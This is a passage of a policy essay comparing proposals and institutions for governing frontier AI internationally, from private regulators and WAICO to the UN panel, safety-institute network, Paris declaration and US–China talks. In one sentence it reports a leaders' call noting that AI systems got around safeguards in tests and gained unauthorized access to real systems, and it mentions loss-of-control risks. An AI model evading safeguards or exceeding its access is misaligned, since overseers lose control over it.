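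Ball also doubts that governments would equip the regulator properly. The US agency that enforces chip export controls is underfunded and has outdated computer systems, even though both parties support it. Developers might also not trust a regulator with their secrets, for fear that officials would use the information against them.

Under Ball's alternative, a legislature sets up a commission, which licenses several private regulators. A developer can choose to join one of them. The private regulator publishes safety and security standards and audits the developer every year. In return, the developer is shielded from victims' lawsuits under tort law, the law of wrongful injury, when a customer misuses its model, unless the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

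Developers could all pick the most lenient private regulator. Ball's proposal discourages this by letting the commission revoke a regulator's licence for negligence, which removes legal protection from every developer it certified. A careful company therefore has a reason to avoid a regulator that also certifies careless ones. This works best when certification is spread across several regulators. If one regulator certified most of the industry, revoking its licence would expose all those companies to lawsuits at once, and the commission might hesitate to do it.

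In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a less competitive version. According to the Geneva Graduate Institute, he wants one standards body to vet frontier models before they reach the American market. AI companies would fund the body, and it would answer to the US government. It would be modeled on FINRA, the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers.

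Ball sees "currently no path" to international governance because the United States and China are in a long struggle over many issues. Ball also asks how anyone could police limits without worldwide surveillance of AI use. This second objection is weaker against a body that inspects a few developers instead of their customers. Ball does not oppose diplomacy but would first build a working American system and make it easy to export, partly because private organizations cross borders more easily than governments do.

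This arrangement would probably be difficult to export. Protection from lawsuits is valuable to a company that fears American juries, but much less valuable to a Chinese developer with few American customers, or to any developer in a country whose courts rarely award large damages. Joining is also voluntary, so the developer that other countries most want inspected could stay out.

### What a standing body would add

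Neutral verification is the best reason to have an international organization as well. Each government can inspect its own developers, but a rival has little reason to believe the result. Letting the rival inspect them is harder than it was with missiles, because an inspector who sees how a company trains its models could take valuable methods home. A neutral inspector could report that a company stayed within the rules and keep the details secret. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists several things outsiders could verify now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, where it is, whether it is used to train models or run them, and whether the developer completed its safety tests.

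Ball's argument about trust partly supports this. Ball wants a neutral intermediary because companies won't share sensitive information with each other or with a regulator they fear, and offers the Frontier Model Forum as an early example. Governments have a similar problem with each other. But China would hardly regard an association of mostly American developers, or a private auditor with an American licence, as neutral. An international organization would have a chance of being trusted if China and the United States both helped choose its staff and neither controlled its budget.

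Another reason for a standing body is that more countries will be able to train dangerous models if the cost of a given ability keeps falling, and a treaty between the United States and China would not bind them. A standing body would have rules for admitting new members and inspectors who already knew what to look for, though it couldn't force anyone to join. It could also survive a withdrawal, as the Paris Agreement has, whereas a treaty between two countries ends when one of them leaves.

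Countries that depend on frontier AI but don't build it also have a claim to a say in its governance. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* describes how US restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, raised the prospect in June 2026 of foreign users and even allied institutions losing access overnight. A national regulator answers to its own government, and a bilateral treaty would give these countries no seat. A standing body could require consultation, or at least notice, before a government cut off other countries. The US government would have to accept that limit, and its only obvious reason to do so is that repeated cut-offs would push customers towards other suppliers.

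Some countries would rather build their own models than ask for a seat on a central body. Uppsala University (2026) argues for a partnership in which European countries pool chips and energy. But Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and nobody has yet shown that the newest methods for spreading a training run over many sites work at the scale of the largest models. If the partnership succeeded, it would also create another frontier developer to inspect.

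These reasons justify a much smaller organization than the one people imagined for all AI. Verification requires inspectors and a secure laboratory, but not authority over the WHO.

### Three layers, on the model of banks

Stauffacher proposes three layers of governance to try to get the benefits of central rules without centralizing everything. The first is a binding agreement on extreme risks, which would cover only models that exceed a compute threshold and also show abilities well beyond the previous state of the art, whoever built them. In the second, states and developers would voluntarily share testing methods, incident report formats and model documentation standards, and recognize each other's safety assessments. The third leaves other rules to each country, which Stauffacher compares to federalism because countries can learn from each other's different rules.

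The second layer could do much of the everyday work. *Position* (2026) proposes machine-readable technical standards for describing AI risks. It notes that one country may class a system as low-risk and another as high-risk, so the developer has to pay for two assessments. It also warns that standards can shut out small companies and companies from the Global South if compliance is expensive. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) predicts that such work will remain with networks of organizations, because no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate it.

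The bank rules that Stauffacher takes as his model apply to a list of about 30 banks. Regulators chose them based on their size, how closely they were tied to other banks, how easily others could replace them and how complex they were. National authorities supervise these banks, which must hold extra capital and plan how to shut down in an orderly way.

The comparison with banking holds for the choice of whom to regulate. Frontier AI also has a short list of important companies, a size threshold that works poorly by itself, and national governments that want to keep control of everything else. The comparison would hold even better if Stauffacher's threshold applied to developers instead of models, since the bank rules apply to companies.

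The comparison with banks fails because the remedies don't carry over to AI. Extra capital can absorb the financial losses from a bank's failure, but no reserve can absorb a pandemic. Regulators can close a failing bank over a weekend, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Banks also endanger the system when they fail, while an AI company can be doing very well when somebody uses its product to attack a power grid.

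The precedent also has less legal force than the first layer needs, because Stauffacher wants a binding agreement and the international bank standards are not binding until countries adopt them. The Carnegie Endowment paper notes that the Financial Stability Board, which publishes the list of banks, is an informal arrangement based on a memorandum of understanding. Governments adopted the standards because they had just been through the same crisis and wanted each other's banks to be sound, but the American and Chinese governments do not regard each other's AI laboratories that way.

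Global finance has no central body either. The Financial Stability Board works alongside the International Monetary Fund, the Financial Action Task Force and the Basel Committee, which writes the capital rules. Bank regulation is therefore a precedent for strict shared rules on a few companies within a regime complex. Stauffacher's own plan fits that description. The UN's new scientific panel would review the threshold, the UN's Global Dialogue would host negotiations, and national safety institutes, the OECD and the UN's telecommunication agency would do the voluntary work. He names no inspectorate for the binding rules, although verification is the task that most needs a central body. The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence*, the report behind his list of extreme risks, finds that countries as different as the United States, China and Brazil are starting to converge on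 safeguards such as testing before release. It does not advocate a centralized global regime.

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* also uses layers, but puts an organization at the center. Its mandate would be equally narrow, leaving out privacy, bias and market regulation because countries disagree about them. Regions such as the EU could add stricter agreements on top. The organization would enforce its rules by licensing the online connections through which customers use high-risk models, and could revoke the licence of anyone who broke the rules. Like the kill switch that Mottley wanted, this would not work on downloaded copies of a model.

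Bayer thinks the organization might later add branches for ethics, human rights and data governance, which would restore some of the lost breadth. Stauffacher wants states to resist any such expansion. A government that joined only because the mandate was limited to catastrophic risks would have good reason to agree with him, and could threaten to leave if the other members voted to broaden it.

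## What have states built for all AI and for frontier AI?

None of these layered designs exists yet, but by December 2026 governments had built or proposed enough to roughly test the claim that a central body is easier to agree on if it covers only frontier AI. If the claim is right, efforts to govern frontier AI should be further along than efforts to govern AI as a whole. At first sight, they are well behind. The only new intergovernmental organization with a founding treaty covers nearly all civilian AI, and the closest thing to a frontier inspectorate is one sentence in a joint appeal.

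### The UN puts off an agency

In October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UN set up the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, a group of experts, to work out how countries should govern AI together. Its members served as individuals, not for their employers or governments. In their final report of September 2024, they considered an international AI agency and decided not to recommend one yet. They thought states might need an institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks became more serious and more concentrated.

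The condition about concentration fits frontier AI well. In 2026, according to Brookings, a UN scientific panel estimated that the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had roughly 15 percent. Computing power isn't the same as risk, but it is heavily concentrated in these two countries. Governments still disagreed about whether the danger was serious enough.

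The Advisory Body actually recommended much lighter measures: a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for sharing data and a small office in the UN Secretariat. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the report with moving the discussion from principles to institutions. The General Assembly set the terms for the panel and the dialogue in August 2025.

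The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all five UN regions and a three-year mandate. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. They made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicize the evidence. The panel is therefore close to the scientific body Klein and Patrick wanted, and it has no authority over any developer.

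The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met at the same event, has universal membership, but the General Assembly has given it only one more session, in New York in May 2027. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the first meeting, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasized adoption and economic growth.

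Much of this also depended on António Guterres, who announced a global fund for AI and a capacity-building network at the Geneva meeting, two ideas from the 2024 report. He is stepping down after a decade as Secretary-General, and Hickok and colleagues consider the choice of his successor critical for the UN's work on AI.

### An organization in Shanghai

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement on July 16, 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the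 organization had 38 founding members.

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has gone through the agreement article by article. It leaves out military AI, but otherwise the object is about as wide as the one Erdélyi and Goldsmith proposed in 2018. WAICO is supposed to:

- match members that need AI products and services with members that can supply them;
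- train people and help countries build capacity;
- align national strategies, rules and technical standards;
- encourage joint research and open-source development;
- promote global AI governance in step with the UN, and work with other international organizations.

Magliveras describes no power for WAICO to inspect a developer, approve a model or punish a member. He suggests that it might one day issue binding principles, which the UN would find hard to ignore. Doing so would take a much more ambitious organization than the one described in the text.

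A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council tries for consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of the members present and voting. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 votes could carry a decision if nobody abstained. No single country, including China, has a formal veto.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. Magliveras worries that in a three-member WAICO, two members would be a quorum and one could carry a decision alone. One vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds, so this could happen only if the other member abstained. His broader concern about such a small membership is still reasonable, because two or three countries would hardly make a world organization.

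The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6, 2026. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry said three days later that China was the first country to ratify. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also calls it the first of the 38. WAICO then still needed two more ratifications, which should not be hard to get from the other 37 countries.

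Joining is cheap, and members can leave with a year's notice. They pay an annual contribution on a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, which has a special class for the poorest countries. Companies and individuals may also give money if the Council approves and the gift doesn't distort the organization's aims. The Council could therefore let AI developers help fund an organization that works on AI rules.

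The members of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) are mostly in Asia and Africa. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 of them and says most have limited technical capabilities. SESEC, a European project that follows standards in China, leaves open whether WAICO will become truly plural or mainly spread Chinese standards. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China presents itself as speaking for countries "being left behind in the AI race", according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

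At the opening conference, Guterres argued that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI (quoted in Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His position is nearly the opposite of the argument from essential parties.

In discussing China's ratification, the state newspaper Economic Daily described AI governance as badly fragmented. WAICO could reduce the fragmentation among its members if they align their rules. But the United States, Japan and almost all of Europe are not members and already have their own arrangements, so for now WAICO adds one more institution to a fragmented system.

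### An older treaty from Strasbourg

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 members, opened a broad AI treaty for signature in September 2024. It had begun studying the idea in 2019 and drafting the text in 2022. Daily Sabah's *UK, EU, US ink 1st international treaty on artificial intelligence* describes the treaty's main purpose as protecting the human rights of people affected by AI. Governments can meet their obligations through laws, administrative rules or other measures.

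The EU ratified the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence on May 15, 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, although Magliveras wrote that August that nobody had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications, so it was still some way from taking effect.

By signing this treaty, the Biden administration committed the United States to a text on AI in general that would be binding once ratified. The United States has never signed a binding text on frontier AI. But two years after the signing ceremony, very few signatories had ratified the treaty.

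### A network for testing models

The frontier effort that has progressed furthest is a network of government laboratories. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other governments followed. In San Francisco in November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched an international network of these institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

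The institutes compare methods and run tests together. For their first joint exercise they used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, so they didn't need a company's permission. They have no collective right to see an unreleased model, so each government has to arrange access domestically.

In the United States the arrangements are voluntary. The network's American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The order explicitly rules out compulsory licensing. Brookings points out that it gives the lead to the Treasury and two security agencies and leaves unclear whether the center's testers will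 be involved. The network could therefore lose influence in the United States, where its influence matters most, even if no member leaves.

The network includes more of the six essential parties than any other frontier effort that has members. The United States, Japan and South Korea belong to it, and the EU represents the Netherlands. China and Taiwan are missing, and China's absence is more serious. The network cannot force a member to change a law or stop a training run, which is probably why the United States could join so easily.

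### One sentence about an institution

On September 21, 2026, during the UN's annual high-level meetings, the leaders of Norway and Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In it, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission note that AI systems have recently got around safeguards in tests and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and they want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.

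The leaders ask all UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. They don't define a frontier model, name a threshold or say who would do the verifying.

In the Finnish-language launch statement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (Tasavallan presidentti, 2026), Finnish President Alexander Stubb spoke of international institutions in the plural. This may have been only loose phrasing, but the number matters because one body that both sets standards and verifies compliance would centralize frontier governance much more than two bodies that split the work.

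Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatories a day later and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the countries that had not signed. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, so this is not just a European project. But the Netherlands was the only one of the six essential parties to sign, and most of the governments asking for verification have no frontier developer of their own.

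Singapore went a little further on September 26, when its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly that states should explore every option, including a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention establishes principles and institutions first and leaves stricter rules to later agreements. Balakrishnan also thought AI might need an institution to set common technical standards, like the UN's telecommunication agency or the IAEA (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He thought it was too late for a halt because of superpower rivalry and the money at stake.

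The speech leaves open whether Singapore's convention would cover all AI or only frontier AI. Two of the risks it names, loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons of mass destruction, are the ones usually associated with frontier AI. The third, widespread political, social and economic disruption, could include almost anything. Diplomats drafting a treaty from the speech would have to decide again how much of AI to cover.

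A framework convention postpones the breadth–depth trade-off. States join while their obligations are light, and negotiators add depth afterwards. This worked well for the ozone layer, where the Montreal Protocol followed a much weaker convention within two years. It worked badly for the climate, where the United States joined the 1992 convention but stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol. Frontier AI is probably closer to the climate case, because makers of ozone-depleting chemicals had substitutes, whereas no substitute for a frontier model does the same work without the same risks.

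### Paris without a central body

France, which had not signed the September call, hosted its own meeting on November 9. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. All except France had also signed in September. The later text lists fewer governments than the September call, but it remained open to others.

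Unlike the September call, it had the signatures of ten companies. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Bengio signed too, for the research organization LawZero.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish their non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that they also pledged to share warnings about serious incidents.

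Under this plan, "competent national authorities" would set or recognize standards for developers and oversee compliance, with independent evaluation. The commitments include no new international body, and the signatories state that no state, company or international organization can manage all the risks alone. The plan targets as narrow a range of AI as OpenAI's 2023 post did, but its institutional design is closer to the patchwork that Kunz and Ó hÉigeartaigh defended in 2020.

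Including companies partly makes up for the American government's absence. OpenAI doesn't need its consent to publish a test result. But if OpenAI stopped publishing, neither France nor Bahrain could make it resume, except perhaps by making publication a condition of selling in their markets.

### Manchester and the G20

Britain joined neither text. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced on November 30 that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham's immediate worry was AI that improves itself without human direction, but beneficial use is a much wider subject, so the compact isn't limited to frontier AI either.

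The United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU all belong to the G20. Apart from the UN, it is the only group in this comparison that is preparing an AI text and includes both the United States and China. The G20 works by consensus, so Burnham will need wording that both countries accept, and the United States boycotted the group's 2025 summit.

Governments may find it easy to agree on the general idea. Burnham wants humans to keep control of AI, and China's government uses almost the same phrase. A central body would exist to settle what counts as control and who checks, and a general promise leaves both open. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Britain would then be asking other governments for commitments it hadn't yet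 put into its own law.

### Washington and Beijing talk

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have been talking directly. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Either side could use such a channel to warn the other that a system has escaped control, or to ask whether a strange cyberattack was deliberate. The channel needs officials to staff it, but no treaty, inspectors or secretariat. Washington and Moscow set up a similar link in 1963, years before they agreed to limit any missiles.

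The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement included that commitment, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

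If Bessent's account is right, the two essential governments' most specific agreement is on military AI, which nearly every proposal for a frontier body leaves out to make agreement easier. Each government fears the other's army most, so a promise about the armies has some value even without verification. Civilian frontier models may matter less to the two leaders than advocates of a frontier body assume.

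### The record side by side

The table compares these efforts as they stood in early December 2026. It leaves out Taiwan, which has no UN seat and belongs to none of the groups listed, so "Missing" covers only the other five essential parties.

| Effort | Object | Members or signatories | Missing | Binding powers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | All AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | Not applicable | None | First report in July 2026 |
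| UN Global Dialogue | All AI | Open to all 193 UN members | None | None | One more session, in May 2027 |
| WAICO | All civilian AI | 38 countries | United States, Japan, South Korea, Netherlands | Dues; no inspection | Signed; needs three ratifications, and China's was the first |
| Council of Europe convention | AI and human rights | EU, United States, Britain, Japan and others | China, South Korea | Binding on those that ratify | EU ratified in May 2026; not in force |
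| Safety institute network | Testing of advanced models | Ten founding members | China | None | Working since 2024 |
| September call | Frontier models | 20 countries and the European Commission at launch | United States, China, Japan, South Korea | None; asks states to explore a body with verification | Open for signature |
| Singapore's convention | Catastrophic risks and wider disruption | None yet | Not applicable | Undecided | An idea in a speech |
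| Paris declaration | Frontier models | Six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups | United States, China, Japan, South Korea | None; relies on national authorities | Open for signature |
| Manchester Compact | Human control, incidents and beneficial use | None yet; planned for the G20 | Not applicable | Undecided | Planned for 2027 |
| US–China dialogue | Incidents and some military AI | Two governments | Chip suppliers other than the United States | None published | Announced in September 2026 |

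### Why WAICO's lead proves little

WAICO is ahead on every formal measure, with a text, a headquarters, members and a ratification. But members only have to pay dues, and may get training, technology and partners in return, so its progress is almost no evidence of whether states would accept a strict body for all AI. The institution in the September call would require members to let somebody check what their developers were doing.

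It is fairer to compare institutions that require similar commitments. The institute network started a year after Bletchley. WAICO went from proposal to signature in a year, and the UN took about as long to turn the Advisory Body's report into a panel and a dialogue. Among these institutions, which require little, narrowing the object to frontier AI made no visible difference to how quickly they were set up. States have not built any institution with the power to inspect developers, either for all AI or for frontier AI, so the same comparison can't be made for institutions of that kind.

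Nobody in this record proposes an inspectorate for all AI. The governments that want verification have apparently concluded that they could ask for it only at the frontier, which is some evidence for narrowing. The evidence is weak because they may never have considered verification for all AI, and because their own proposal is still only to "explore" it at the frontier.

WAICO also had China as a sponsor, with money, diplomats and models to share. Norway and Finland can't offer anything comparable. Many of the same countries might have signed if China had sponsored a frontier-only organization on equally generous terms, so we can't tell from the record how much of WAICO's support came from its covering all AI and how much came from China's sponsorship.

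But what a sponsor can offer probably depends on whether the institution covers all AI or only frontier AI. China could offer training and technology to 37 countries because its organization covers AI in general. A sponsor of a frontier inspectorate can mainly offer protection, and countries get most of that without joining. In their Geneva submissions, governments put capacity-building first, which suggests that this difference matters. People who argue for covering only frontier AI focus on how many states have to agree, and tend to overlook what the others would gain by joining.

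The absence of the United States matters less for WAICO than it would for an inspectorate. WAICO can train officials in Lesotho without American permission, and thirty-eight countries are enough to run an organization of that kind. An inspectorate without the United States would miss most of the developers it was set up to inspect, so even a hundred member countries might not be enough.

The United States does join international partnerships, so its absence elsewhere doesn't reflect a general dislike of them. Since December 2025 it has led Pax Silica, a non-binding partnership to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. By the summer of 2026 the partnership had 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and Taiwan had endorsed its principles separately. Together with the United States, these four are the chip suppliers in Belfield's plan. Pax Silica aims to keep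 chips flowing among friendly countries and doesn't require buyers to regulate their AI developers.

Defenders of the frontier proposals can also say that governments took them up more recently. In December 2026, less than three months had passed since a group of governments first requested an IAEA for AI, though OpenAI's founders and Guterres were talking about one in 2023, two years before Li proposed WAICO. If the request moved as fast as WAICO did, a treaty would be ready for signature by September 2027.

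The two kinds of effort don't have to compete for members, because some states can join both without giving up much. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both the WAICO agreement and the September call, and Kazakhstan also joined Pax Silica. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI, and two months later he endorsed a separate institution for frontier models.

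The September signatories have two obvious chances to turn their appeal into negotiations. One is the Global Dialogue's session in New York in May 2027, which every UN member can attend but to which the United States may again send an adviser. The other is Britain's G20, which needs both the United States and China to agree.
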